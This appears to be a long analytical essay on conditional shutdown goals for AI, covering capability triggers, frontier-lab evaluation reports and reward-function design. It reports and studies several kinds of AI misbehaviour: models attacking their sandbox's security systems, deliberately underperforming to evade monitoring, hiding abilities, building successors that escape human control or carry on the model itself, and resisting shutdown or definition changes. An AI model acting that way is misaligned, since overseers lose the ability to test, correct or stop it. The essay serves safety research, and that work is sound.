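In a note to their draft, Goldstein and Robinson consider a shutdown-seeking system that people promise to switch off once it has made enough paperclips. The system might build specialised assistants that do not seek shutdown and could be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson do not think this is a serious problem, because an AI system that designs another faces much the same difficulties as human designers. The new system might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. A shutdown-seeking designer would therefore want a safe assistant,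 and it might well give the assistant a shutdown goal, because such goals suit any task.

Goldstein and Robinson are right that the designer has a reason to keep its assistant in check, because an out-of-control assistant could spoil the paperclips and leave the designer without its reward. This answers Gwern's question of why the designer should care what other systems do when its goal concerns only its own shutdown.

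But that is not a reason to make the assistant safe for people. Another commenter on the draft observed that the designer's idea of "safe" may differ from ours, and that controlling an assistant may be easier than giving it good goals. In the commenter's example, people promise to shut a system down if it builds them an AI research assistant. The system builds an assistant that has its own goals, and stops it from breaking free for as long as necessary. People check that the assistant is useful and let the system shut down. The assistant then starts trying to escape human control. This is a good reply to Goldstein and Robinson, because the system needs the assistant to behave only until people let the system shut down. A system with a conditional goal and a continuing task would have to control its assistant for longer, but it could still do so without giving the assistant good goals.

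Hao and Ho also tested a scenario in which a model had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. Models without the identity training set the successor up to follow the human operator in 96 per cent of answers. The Family, Goal and Preference models instead made it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent. Models may therefore pass something of themselves on, as Goldstein and Robinson expect, but here they did so instead of leaving the successor under human control. The experiment did not include a shutdown goal, so it did not test whether a system would pass one on.

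Even if most successors inherited the goal, some might not. Gwern argues that evolution would strongly favour any variant that had lost the goal, because it would keep running while the others shut themselves down. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system gain a dangerous capability, and 10 of them no longer have the conditional goal. If the other 990 shut down as intended, every copy still running has the capability and lacks the goal. This selection is weaker than under a plain shutdown goal, because it begins only once the capability arises.

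### Does the proposal assume what it should provide?

Defining "itself" by exact identity would leave out dangerous variants, so a goal meant to include them all needs a practical test of what belongs to the system. According to Gwern, the only kind available is to ask whether something humans consider bad would happen if the system didn't count a given file as part of itself and switch it off. A system that could answer reliably would already know which outcomes people consider bad. Developers who could build such a system would have solved a much harder problem, and could have it avoid those outcomes directly. Gwern calls this passing the buck, and thinks that many safety proposals do it and then hide the gap under a series of patches.

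The argument is strong against a goal that has to cover every harmful variant a clever system might create, but weaker against a goal for one particular setting. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can keep a record of every process that uses the model's weights, or weights derived from them, and define shutdown as the end of all those processes, without having to predict harm. The definition stops working once the system can move to other machines, so it is least useful when the dangerous capability is hacking or escape. The definition might be adequate for a system that became dangerously good at chemistry but could not leave the servers.

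Sceptics also doubt that the shutdown clause would ever help. If the rest of the system's goal is right, the system will use even a dangerous capability only in ways that people would approve of. If the rest is wrong, the developers have already failed to give the system the goal they intended, so they have little reason to trust the shutdown clause and would need a control outside the system.

Conitzer offers a shutdown goal as a failsafe, which developers would add after using every other technique they had to make the system's ordinary objective safe. This is a good reply if the objective and the shutdown goal tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose that the objective is wrong in 10 per cent of systems and the shutdown goal fails in 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, both occur in only 2 per cent of systems. But if the same fault in training usually spoils both, the shutdown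 goal might fail in 90 per cent of the systems with a wrong objective. Both failures would then occur in 9 per cent of systems, and the shutdown goal would remove only a tenth of the risk.

An off command is much easier to describe than human welfare, which gives some reason to hope that the failsafe could work without progress on other safety problems. Gwern's argument is a reason to doubt this for any clause broad enough to cover copies and successors, since the system would need the same understanding of harm to apply it. Conitzer accepts that the failsafe depends partly on such progress. For example, if developers learned to specify what it means to affect the world as little as possible, they could tell a system more precisely to press the button and do nothing else.

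## What counts as having a dangerous capability

Even if developers can define the system and what it means for it to shut down, they still have to define what counts as having the dangerous capability. The conditional goal keeps people safe only if a system that doesn't meet this definition is harmless, and it leaves the system useful only if ordinary work doesn't meet the definition. Both conditions are hard to satisfy for hacking because it is very close to ordinary programming. They are somewhat easier to satisfy for designing a new biological weapon, because fewer everyday jobs need the same skills.

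### Having an ability, using it and passing a test

An AI system can have a dangerous capability without using it, just as a locksmith who never burgles a house is still able to. A test for the capability can also be wrong, since an apprentice who opens one lock by luck in an exam may not have the skill to do it again.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding security flaws and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. OpenAI also ran both models on very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never tried under these test conditions, although it was the more capable model.

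Astra would shut down under a conditional goal about ability, and Sol would shut down under one about use. A goal about use, such as "never break into a computer without permission, or shut down," depends on an event that people can observe and lets a system keep its programming skill. But the first break-in may already do the damage, and the system would still have its ordinary reasons to become a better hacker. Goldstein and Robinson's wording is about developing the capability, so it is meant to work before anyone is harmed.

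Developers cannot observe an ability directly, so they test for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes testing a version of the model that very rarely refuses for safety reasons, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work in steps. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. If the model fails a test, that shows only that the testers did not get it to succeed with the tools they had.

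A system that loses something by being found capable has a reason to hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

According to the conditional analysis of ability, a long-standing account in philosophy, you can do something if you would do it if you tried. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed a version for machine learning models, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. This fits what testers do. A model that refuses to write an exploit hasn't tried, so its refusal is weak evidence about its ability, and OpenAI has good reason to test a version that doesn't refuse.

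The analysis runs into difficulty when someone is unable to try. Someone with a severe fear of snakes might pick one up easily if she tried, but be unable to make herself try. The analysis counts her as able to do it, which many people find odd. But it is prudent to count a dangerous model as capable even when it refuses, because the refusal may not last. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, so some got through.

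The same difficulty affects tests of a system with a conditional goal. If the goal has taken hold, the system will not try to hack, so testers would need a version without the goal. They would then have to assume that the two versions have the same capabilities despite their different goals.

The analysis also leaves open the circumstances in which the model tries. A model with internet access and security tools can do things it cannot do in a chat window. OpenAI notes that some of Astra's published results come from a version for approved security work, not the default one. Anthropic (2026) offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. Both have the same capabilities if the trigger concerns the underlying model, but only one may count as dangerous if it concerns what a user can get the product to do.

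"Reliably" needs a number too. Suppose a system breaks into a certain server in 2 per cent of its attempts. Nobody would call that reliable, but software can repeat an attempt cheaply. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So a system that almost always fails can be a serious threat if nobody limits its attempts.

Learning poses the most awkward problem for the conditional goal. A capable system that tried to hack for a month might spend three weeks studying and then succeed. On a simple reading of the analysis, it had the ability all along, because it would have succeeded if it had tried. But a goal of not developing a capability assumes a difference between having it and being able to acquire it. Developers could restore that difference with a time limit, for example by counting only what the system could do within an hour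 and without further training. A short limit would miss systems that learn quickly, but if developers lengthened it enough to include them, any good general learner would count as having the capability.

### Too broad or too narrow

The table gives four possible triggers for hacking. All but OpenAI's definition are invented examples.

| Trigger | Harmless systems it would shut down | Dangerous systems it would miss |
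|---|---|---|
| Can find security flaws in a program | Most good programming assistants | Systems that get in by tricking people |
| Can write a working exploit for a published flaw | Assistants for security staff | Systems that get in by tricking people |
| Meets OpenAI's Critical definition | Systems that only help defenders | Systems that can break into a few important targets |
| Has broken into a computer without permission | Few, apart from accidents | Every capable system until its first break-in |

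The broad triggers fail because programming and hacking share many steps. To fix a crash, a programmer looks for the input that caused it, and an attacker often begins the same way. A system that had to avoid this skill, or shut down, could not do much programming. It might also write worse code, since it can't guard against flaws it can't recognise.

Developers already have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security and tasks that simply run for a long time. Such a false alarm delays or stops a user's task, but with a shutdown goal it would shut down the whole system.

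Developers can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones more easily than they can separate harmful skills from legitimate ones. Anthropic tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on 61 harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Haiku refused 84.3 per cent of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9 per cent of the permitted ones, though both kinds require much the same knowledge. A developer who lets a model keep that knowledge can judge each request by its purpose, but a shutdown trigger based on ability can't take purpose into account.

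A trigger that is too narrow lets an AI system stop just short of it. Suppose developers keep 100 well-protected test systems and set the trigger at breaking into 30 of them. If hacking helps the AI with its task, the AI has a reason to improve until it can break into 29. That much skill may be enough to reach the one server that matters. Lowering the trigger to 10 would help, but the AI would then have to give up more of its useful skill.

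Sometimes a definition's wording leaves a gap. A model reaches OpenAI's High level, which is below Critical, if it can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish, or automate the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that AI systems might greatly increase what human hackers can do before they automate anything, and that the Critical level sounds extremely high. This is a serious objection to using either definition as a shutdown trigger. A system could help a human attacker with each step and still not reach High, as long as the person did enough of the work.

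The system could also reach the same end with a skill that is not on the list. OpenAI does not track persuasion under its framework, on the grounds that the risks do not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm, and handles it through other policies. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) does include persuasion, as a dramatic fall in the cost of changing people's minds. If developers copied OpenAI's list into a conditional goal, a system that could not hack might still talk an employee into giving it a password.

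A list of dangerous abilities, even one that included persuasion, would not cover combinations of abilities. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills could undermine other safeguards if it could also carry out long series of actions without direction. Either ability may be tolerable without the other. A list of ten abilities has 45 pairs, and developers would need to decide how much of one ability makes a given amount of the other dangerous.

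### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that, given only a general aim, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets from start to finish.

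On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and the opinions of experts. The preliminary results were too strong for OpenAI to keep saying that Astra lacked the capability, but it did not yet claim that Astra had it.

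The positive finding came on 1 September, after more tests. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol while writing far less text, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

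Experts then examined what Astra could do to a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Its attack on the operating system gave an ordinary user's account full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can do dangerous things, but they are not enough on their own to establish whether it meets the definition. A browser, a browser component and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the definition gives no number. OpenAI had to judge that success against these targets would carry over to others. This is reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the software that people work hardest to protect, but someone who wanted direct evidence from power stations or banks could have waited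 longer. OpenAI's framework allows for such judgements, with an internal safety group reviewing the test results and any other evidence, such as doubts about how well a test works, and the company's leadership making the final decision.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and concluded that it had not reached CB-2.

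The CB-1 decision about Opus 5.5 was a precaution. Anthropic found the model broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to give such help, so it treated Opus 5.5 the same way. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. The decision therefore does not show that a beginner could make a weapon with Opus 5.5's help.

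For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on what experts saw when they tried to get dangerous help from the model. Opus 5.5 had trouble producing original ideas. It sometimes misdescribed research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and it made mistakes that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses kept the model from replacing scarce human experts.

Anthropic resolved doubt in opposite ways in the two decisions. It could not be sure that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but treated it as if it had. For CB-2, it took the weaknesses as enough reason to say that the model had not reached the threshold, though it still restricted access to biological research skills that people could use for harm as well as good. A conditional goal would need an explicit rule for doubtful cases, because the system has to either shut down or carry on.

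Comparing models by general ability can miss a small model that is unusually good at the relevant skill, because abilities do not all rise together. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 for weapons skills only with automated tests, because it is less capable overall than the company's leading models. Yet it did better than Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It had trouble using the predictions to design new sequences, so the result did not change Anthropic's conclusion.

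### Turning a judgement into a trigger

These decisions took weeks of testing and depended on people who could ask for more evidence. A system with a conditional goal would need either their verdict or a simpler measurement it could make itself.

Karnofsky discusses commitments by developers to have safeguards ready once a model reaches a capability threshold. To make these thresholds less vague, he suggests that developers describe a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test they could in principle run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Developers could then run cheaper tests of skills the task requires, since a model that fails one of them probably can't do the whole task.

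Limit evals would make better triggers than quizzes about biology or lists of known software flaws, because a system could hardly pass one without being close to the real capability. Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass and still be unable to cause harm outside the test. He thinks developers should still assume a strong possibility of danger, because they would have no practical way left to check. That assumption is sensible when it leads to extra safeguards, but it is a harder choice when it leads to shutdown. Limit evals are also too slow and expensive to run every time a system learns something.

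Whatever the test, developers have to decide how sure the system should be that it has the capability before it shuts down. In the earlier example with shutdown worth 0, a system facing a certain penalty of 200 would carry on until it was about 91 per cent sure. With a penalty of 10,000, it would shut down at about 1 per cent. The wording "cannot rule out" is closer to the second standard. A system that followed that wording would have stopped on 7 August, while one that waited for OpenAI's finding that it had the capability would have run for another 25 days.

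Some definitions can't identify a dangerous capability in time. One way a model can count as Critical in AI self-improvement under OpenAI's definition is by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and being able to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It would trigger a shutdown only after the system had been using the capability for months. The definition's alternative criterion, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", would be met earlier but is much less precise.

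Other thresholds depend on the outside world. OpenAI defines its High level for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model helps a beginner compared with the tools available in 2021. Its cyber definitions depend on how well people have protected their computers. If people fixed the flaws that a system knew how to exploit, the system could lose the capability without changing. It could also gain the capability if people became careless, and it could not detect either change by examining itself.

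Developers also revise their definitions. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to focus on help for teams with moderate resources and expert support, and now depends on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced plans to revise its own framework. People can start using a new definition as soon as they publish it, but a system trained on the old one would have to accept the change, and it may have a reason to resist.

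The trigger's yes-or-no form differs from some current practice. According to *Section 2* of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests on an earlier model, the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on its overall risk. Developers can respond to that risk with many safeguards, while a shutdown goal allows only shutting down.

These problems don't rule out every trigger. If a dangerous capability is narrow and unrelated to the system's work, developers could set the trigger well below the dangerous level and accept some false alarms. A system that schedules trains, for example, loses little by staying unable to design viruses. Staying below such a trigger would make the system safer in one respect, but not safe in general. A programming system has no comparable margin for hacking, because its ordinary work requires many of the same skills.

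### Abilities a system chooses and abilities training gives it

A system chooses to acquire an ability when it acts to get it, perhaps by studying attack techniques during its work or by writing itself a new tool. Training gives it an ability when developers adjust its weights and it can then do something new. The first half of the conditional goal, not developing the capability, removes a reason for the system to choose to acquire it, but can't prevent training from producing it without the system's choice.

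Today's models seem to get most of their abilities from training. Anthropic describes a pretraining stage, in which the model acquires its language abilities from large collections of data, and a post-training stage, which shapes its behaviour to fit the values Anthropic intends. Developers would probably add a conditional shutdown goal in post-training. By then, the model might already have acquired much of the dangerous capability, before the goal could give it any incentive not to.

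Astra may have become better at hacking as a side effect of becoming better at programming. The evaluations that alarmed OpenAI in August showed large advances in both programming and cybersecurity. We would expect this if hacking skill comes with general programming skill, although the two rising together doesn't prove it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Astra was trying to learn to hack.

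Developers have some control over these abilities. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi says that model is relatively weak at cyberattacks and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. The developer decides what to train on, so the developer's incentive is the useful one here. Leaving material out is less promising for hacking than for weapons, because a model can learn much of hacking from ordinary code.

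A system can also gain an ability because someone else gives it better tools. A better scaffold could suddenly make a harmless system dangerous, without any change to its weights or any decision by the system. OpenAI's framework covers both new models and significant changes in how people can use existing ones, including new features.

The boundary between chosen and trained-in abilities is not always sharp. The more influence a system has over its own training, the more the goal of not developing a dangerous capability can affect which abilities it gains. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from what it does, so one that already had the conditional goal might avoid hacking exercises and get less practice. AI systems would also have more influence if they took over the research that produces their successors. Anthropic does not think this is close. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on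 a test made from engineering problems that Anthropic staff had solved, and the company would expect 85 per cent from a model able to replace its researchers.

For now, the goal depends mostly on its second half, shutting down if the capability arises anyway. That half works only if the system recognises that it has the capability. A newly trained model has no record of becoming able to hack, so it may not notice that it can. Developers could tell it the results of their tests, but they could then also switch it off themselves, so the goal would help mainly by leaving the system with no reason to resist. If ordinary training gave every new model the capability, every model that recognised it would shut down when first used. The shutdowns would alert the developers, much as they would under the plain shutdown goal, but the developers would have no working system until they changed the training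 or the trigger.

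## Writing the condition into a reward function

Goldstein and Robinson ended their note with the open problem of how to design a reward function that has the goal's conditional structure. If the training environment contains a reliable label for "this system has the capability", there is a simple solution. Developers can give the system a small reward for each step it runs without the label, penalize it for each step it runs with the label, and give it zero reward after shutdown. Supplying the label is hard because an ability is not an event that happens at a particular step. Even with a good label, a careless change to the rewards can reverse the goal, and a system that never encounters the label in training does not learn what to do when it appears.

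### What a reward can depend on

Theorists usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a) to the step. The agent's return is the sum

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

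where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return. A reward of this kind is called Markov because it depends only on the current step, whatever came before.

The formula depends only on the agent's states and actions, not on what the agent could have done. Suppose two systems spend a day sorting invoices, and only one of them could have broken into the payroll server, though it never tried. Both went through the same states and took the same actions, so both get the same return.

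Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied instructions that depend on possibilities, which they call modal tasks. In their main example, an agent must always be able to return to its starting state. It never has to go back, but it has to keep the option open. They define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the transition function, so that it can depend on what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take. They prove two things about such rewards:

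- In any single environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does.
- Unless the modal reward is "vacuous", no ordinary reward function ranks policies as it does in every environment.

A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward function would give the same ranking under every transition function. The second result follows directly from this definition, so the important question is whether a given instruction is vacuous.

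An ordinary reward function usually can't express an instruction about what a system is able to do. Two hypothetical office networks are identical except for a program in folder A. In the first network, the program would open the payroll server to anyone who ran it, and in the second it does nothing. A system can sort its invoices in folder A or, a little more slowly, in folder B, and it never runs the program. Each plan leads to the same events in both networks, so an ordinary reward function has to rank the two plans the same way in both. An instruction to stay away from places that give access to payroll would favour folder B in the first network and folder A, which is faster, in the second.

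Developers who know about the program can attach a penalty to folder A. Skalse and Abate consider this kind of solution unsatisfactory because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and a list of every state to avoid, whereas a major reason to use reinforcement learning is that an agent can learn in an environment nobody knows in detail.

### Does the result cover the conditional goal?

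A modal reward captures the condition only partly, because it depends on the environment and not on the agent. "Could" means that some sequence of actions would lead to the outcome, no matter who takes them. In that sense, any system with a keyboard can already open a safe with a twelve-digit code, since one of the sequences it could type is the right one. Developers who worry about hacking are worried that a particular system could find the right sequence, which depends on its weights.

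The result applies more directly if the weights count as part of the state. Whether a given set of weights would succeed at hacking, if told to try, is then a fact about the transition function. In a fixed environment, an ordinary reward function could express the condition by labelling every set of weights that can hack. But nobody could list them all, and a security update to the target would make the list wrong.

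The result also depends on a strict definition of expressing a task. Skalse and Abate mostly require the reward function to rank all policies correctly. If developers only need the right policy to rank highest, there is a suitable Markov reward for any policy that chooses one fixed action in each state. The reward is 0 for that action and −1 for any other. So there is a Markov reward for which the best policy is to work in unlabelled states and shut down in states labelled "capable".

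Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward function also has to rank the imperfect ones. Under the simple rule of 0 and −1, a system that keeps running for one step after gaining the capability loses no more reward than one that misfiles an invoice. Despite the impossibility result, developers can write a usable reward function once they have the label, but the theory gives them no way to produce the label from the system's behavior.

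### Measuring ability during training

Skalse and Abate outline, but have not tested, a method for training agents on modal tasks. Besides its main task, the agent learns to estimate how well it could do at certain side tasks, which they call affordances. To keep an agent from getting close to danger, for example, the designers would set up a side task that gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a steep discount, such as a factor of 0.7 per step. At each step, the method reduces the main reward by the most the agent could get from the side task. This penalty is 1 if the agent could enter an unsafe state on its next move, 0.7 if it would need two moves, and 0.7⁹, or about 0.04, if it would need ten.

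A side task of breaking into a server would give developers a running measure of hacking ability that the reward function could use. But the agent estimates this ability by learning which action would best advance the break-in from each state, and the method requires it to keep exploring every action. By the end of training, the agent would have learned to break into servers through this measurement process, gaining the capability the goal was supposed to prevent. The method is better suited to abilities that depend on where the agent is, such as being able to return to the start, or to skills that are harmless to practise.

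Another option is a reward that depends on what happens inside the system. The post *Reward Function Design* calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in the literature are behaviorist, though curiosity rewards are an exception. The post argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce systems that only pretend to cooperate, because a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught.

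By the same reasoning, a penalty for being able to hack is in practice a penalty for passing the hacking test. The post's argument is mainly about a kind of brain-like AI that nobody has invented yet. It applies to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning, so it is a warning about where training may lead, not a finding about existing systems.

If developers could recognise hacking skill in a system's internal activity, they could penalise the skill even if the system never displayed it. Training would then favour any change that removed the signs of the skill, including changes that left the skill intact. *Reward Function Design* describes a general version of this problem, called over-sculpting, in which training fits a system's motives so closely to the reward function that the system exploits the function's errors. Developers could stop adjusting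 the motives, but the post describes a single cut-off as too crude and offers no complete solution.

### Capability as an event in a history

The word "develop" in the conditional goal refers to a change over time. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, can state such goals precisely. It has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "at the next step" (X). If c stands for "the system has the capability" and d for "the system has shut down", the conditional goal has at least three versions:

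| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (G not-c) or (F d) | The system never has the capability, or it shuts down at some time |
| G (if c, then F d) | Whenever the system has the capability, it shuts down sooner or later |
| G (if c, then X d) | Whenever the system has the capability, it is off at the next step |

The first formula is Goldstein and Robinson's either-or wording. Only the third sets a deadline. The first and second are equivalent if shutdown is permanent. If the system can restart, the first would let it shut down once on its first day and then acquire any dangerous capability, while the second would require it to shut down again after acquiring one.

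Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic can describe only what actually happens, not what is possible. The letter c must therefore stand for something observable, such as a test result, and the logic does not make that test a good one.

A reward that depends only on the final outcome would ignore how the system got there. *Reward Function Design* contrasts a plan under which people remain in control with one under which they end up in control, which could involve disempowering them for a while. Similarly, if developers scored a system only on whether it ended up without the ability to hack, it could learn to hack, use the skill and then delete it.

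A reward machine, a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, can add the necessary memory. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes a simple version that other researchers introduced in 2019. At each step, a labelling function determines which statements on a list are true, such as "there is fire here" or "this is the goal". The machine moves to a new internal state according to those labels, and the reward depends on the move.

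For the conditional goal, a machine with three states is enough:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| From "harmless" to "harmless" | +1 |
| From "harmless" to "capable", or from "capable" to "capable" | −2 |
| From any state to "off", or from "off" to "off" | 0 |

Designers also have to decide whether the machine can move from "capable" back to "harmless", which settles whether "develop" means a past event or a present state. They could add states that count steps to give the system a grace period before the penalty begins.

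The conditional structure is easy to capture, because anyone who has a labelling function for "capable" can write the reward machine in a few lines. But the labelling function raises all the problems of choosing a trigger.

### Why "never" is hard to learn

An agent also has to be able to learn the goal from a limited amount of experience. In an earlier paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked for which formulas of linear temporal logic an agent is guaranteed, with high probability, to learn a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. The number of samples the agent needs is allowed to depend on the size of the environment and on how strict the guarantee is, but not on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

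They prove that an algorithm can give this guarantee for every environment if and only if the formula is "finitary", meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether a run satisfies it. "The system does not have the capability at any of the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "The system never has the capability" is not, because a violation could come at any time. None of the three formulas for the conditional goal is finitary either.

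Their proof builds on a simple example. An agent can choose between two actions. One has a small probability p of taking it to a good state, and the other has the same probability of taking it to a bad state. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent doesn't know which action is which. Until it sees one of the rare moves it can only guess, but over an endless run the wrong action is certain to lead to the bad state eventually. If δ is the acceptable chance of failing to learn a good policy, the agent needs at least log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p) samples. For a δ of 5 per cent, the minimum is:

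| Probability of the rare move at each step | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2.3 million |

No fixed number of samples is enough, because p could always be smaller. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on problems of this kind. In their main example, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as the move became rarer.

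If the bad state is "running with the capability", the example is about the first half of the conditional goal, not developing the capability. A system might have two ways of doing its work, one of which has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of teaching it to hack. Training could easily run for a million steps without producing any evidence that the two ways differ.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, but developers usually know something about theirs. If they know that the off command works, they know that shutting down at once satisfies all three formulas. That policy is useless, but it shows that the difficulty is in learning to work safely, not in satisfying the formulas. Yang and colleagues also mention algorithms that give a guarantee if someone supplies the smallest transition probability in the environment, but nobody knows that number for the emergence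 of a dangerous capability.

Developers could instead use a finitary goal that covers a fixed period. If the chance of gaining the capability is one in a million at each step, the probability of gaining it within 1,000 steps is about 0.1 per cent, which may be acceptable. But a guarantee for 1,000 steps doesn't cover a longer run, and over ten million steps the probability is above 99.99 per cent.

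Discounted reward machines avoid the impossibility result. Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that an agent can learn the objective of a simple reward machine with a guarantee, because the discount makes rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. If every reward is between −2 and 2, the rewards after step H can change the return by at most 2γᴴ ÷ (1 − γ). This bound falls below 0.01 after 73 steps for a discount of 0.9, and after about 12,200 steps for a discount of 0.999.

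The agent can therefore learn this goal because it differs from the original. The machine's objective gives almost no weight to a capability that emerges after step 73, but under the original goal this is a complete failure. The 2023 guarantee is also weaker in another way. It requires only that the number of samples needed be finite and computable in advance, and that number could be far too large for practical training.

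### Shutdown as a penalty or a prize

The rewards in the three-state machine work only because running earns a positive reward without the capability and a negative reward with it. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of r at every step forever is worth r ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10r. Running without the capability is therefore worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and running with the capability is worth −20. This matches the order of the three-level goal.

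These rewards also determine how large a bonus would make the system break the first half of the goal. If the system could acquire the capability, collect a bonus b in that one step, and then shut down, it would get b instead of 10, so it does this only if b is more than 10. Waiting does not change this threshold, because working for some steps and then taking the bonus gives a value between 10 and b. If the system also had to run for one step with the capability before it could shut down, the bonus would have to be above 11.8.

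Now suppose a designer subtracts 2 from every reward for running, perhaps to discourage the system from wasting time. Harmless running now earns −1 a step and is worth −10, and running with the capability earns −4 a step and is worth −40. Shutdown is still worth 0, so it is now the best outcome, and a system with a working shutdown command uses it at once.

If the system can shut down only by first acquiring the capability, it acquires it. If this takes n steps of study at −1 each, followed by one step with the capability at −4 and then shutdown, the total is −10 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ, which is better than −10 however long the study takes. By subtracting a constant, the designer has turned the conditional goal into a plain shutdown goal.

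Adding a constant can cause the opposite failure:

| Change to the rewards | Harmless running | Running with the capability | Shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −20 | 0 | Works, and shuts down if it gains the capability |
| Subtract 2 while running | −10 | −40 | 0 | Seeks shutdown |
| Add 3 while running | 40 | 10 | 0 | Keeps running even with the capability |
| Subtract 2 at every step, including after shutdown | −10 | −40 | −20 | Works, and shuts down if it gains the capability |

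The last row shows why this is surprising. In an endless process, adding the same number to every reward shifts all the values equally and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The choices change here because the number is added to every reward except the one after shutdown, which stays at zero.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, but no real computer could run it. The probabilities in its model of the world can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of zero.

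If no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it immediately, provided it has a better option. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of the rewards determines how strong the agent's drive for self-preservation is.

The conditional goal needs both positive and negative rewards, so it is easier to break than either of these cases. In the worked example, it works only if the designer adds a constant between −1 and 2. Ordinary task rewards could cross those limits even if nobody changed the rule. If a difficult assignment earned a negative reward on average, a harmless system would shut down to avoid it. If the capability raised the system's reward by more than 2 a step, the system would have a reason to keep running with it. Designers can reduce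 the risk by giving "off" an explicit reward and comparing it with the other rewards whenever they change the task.

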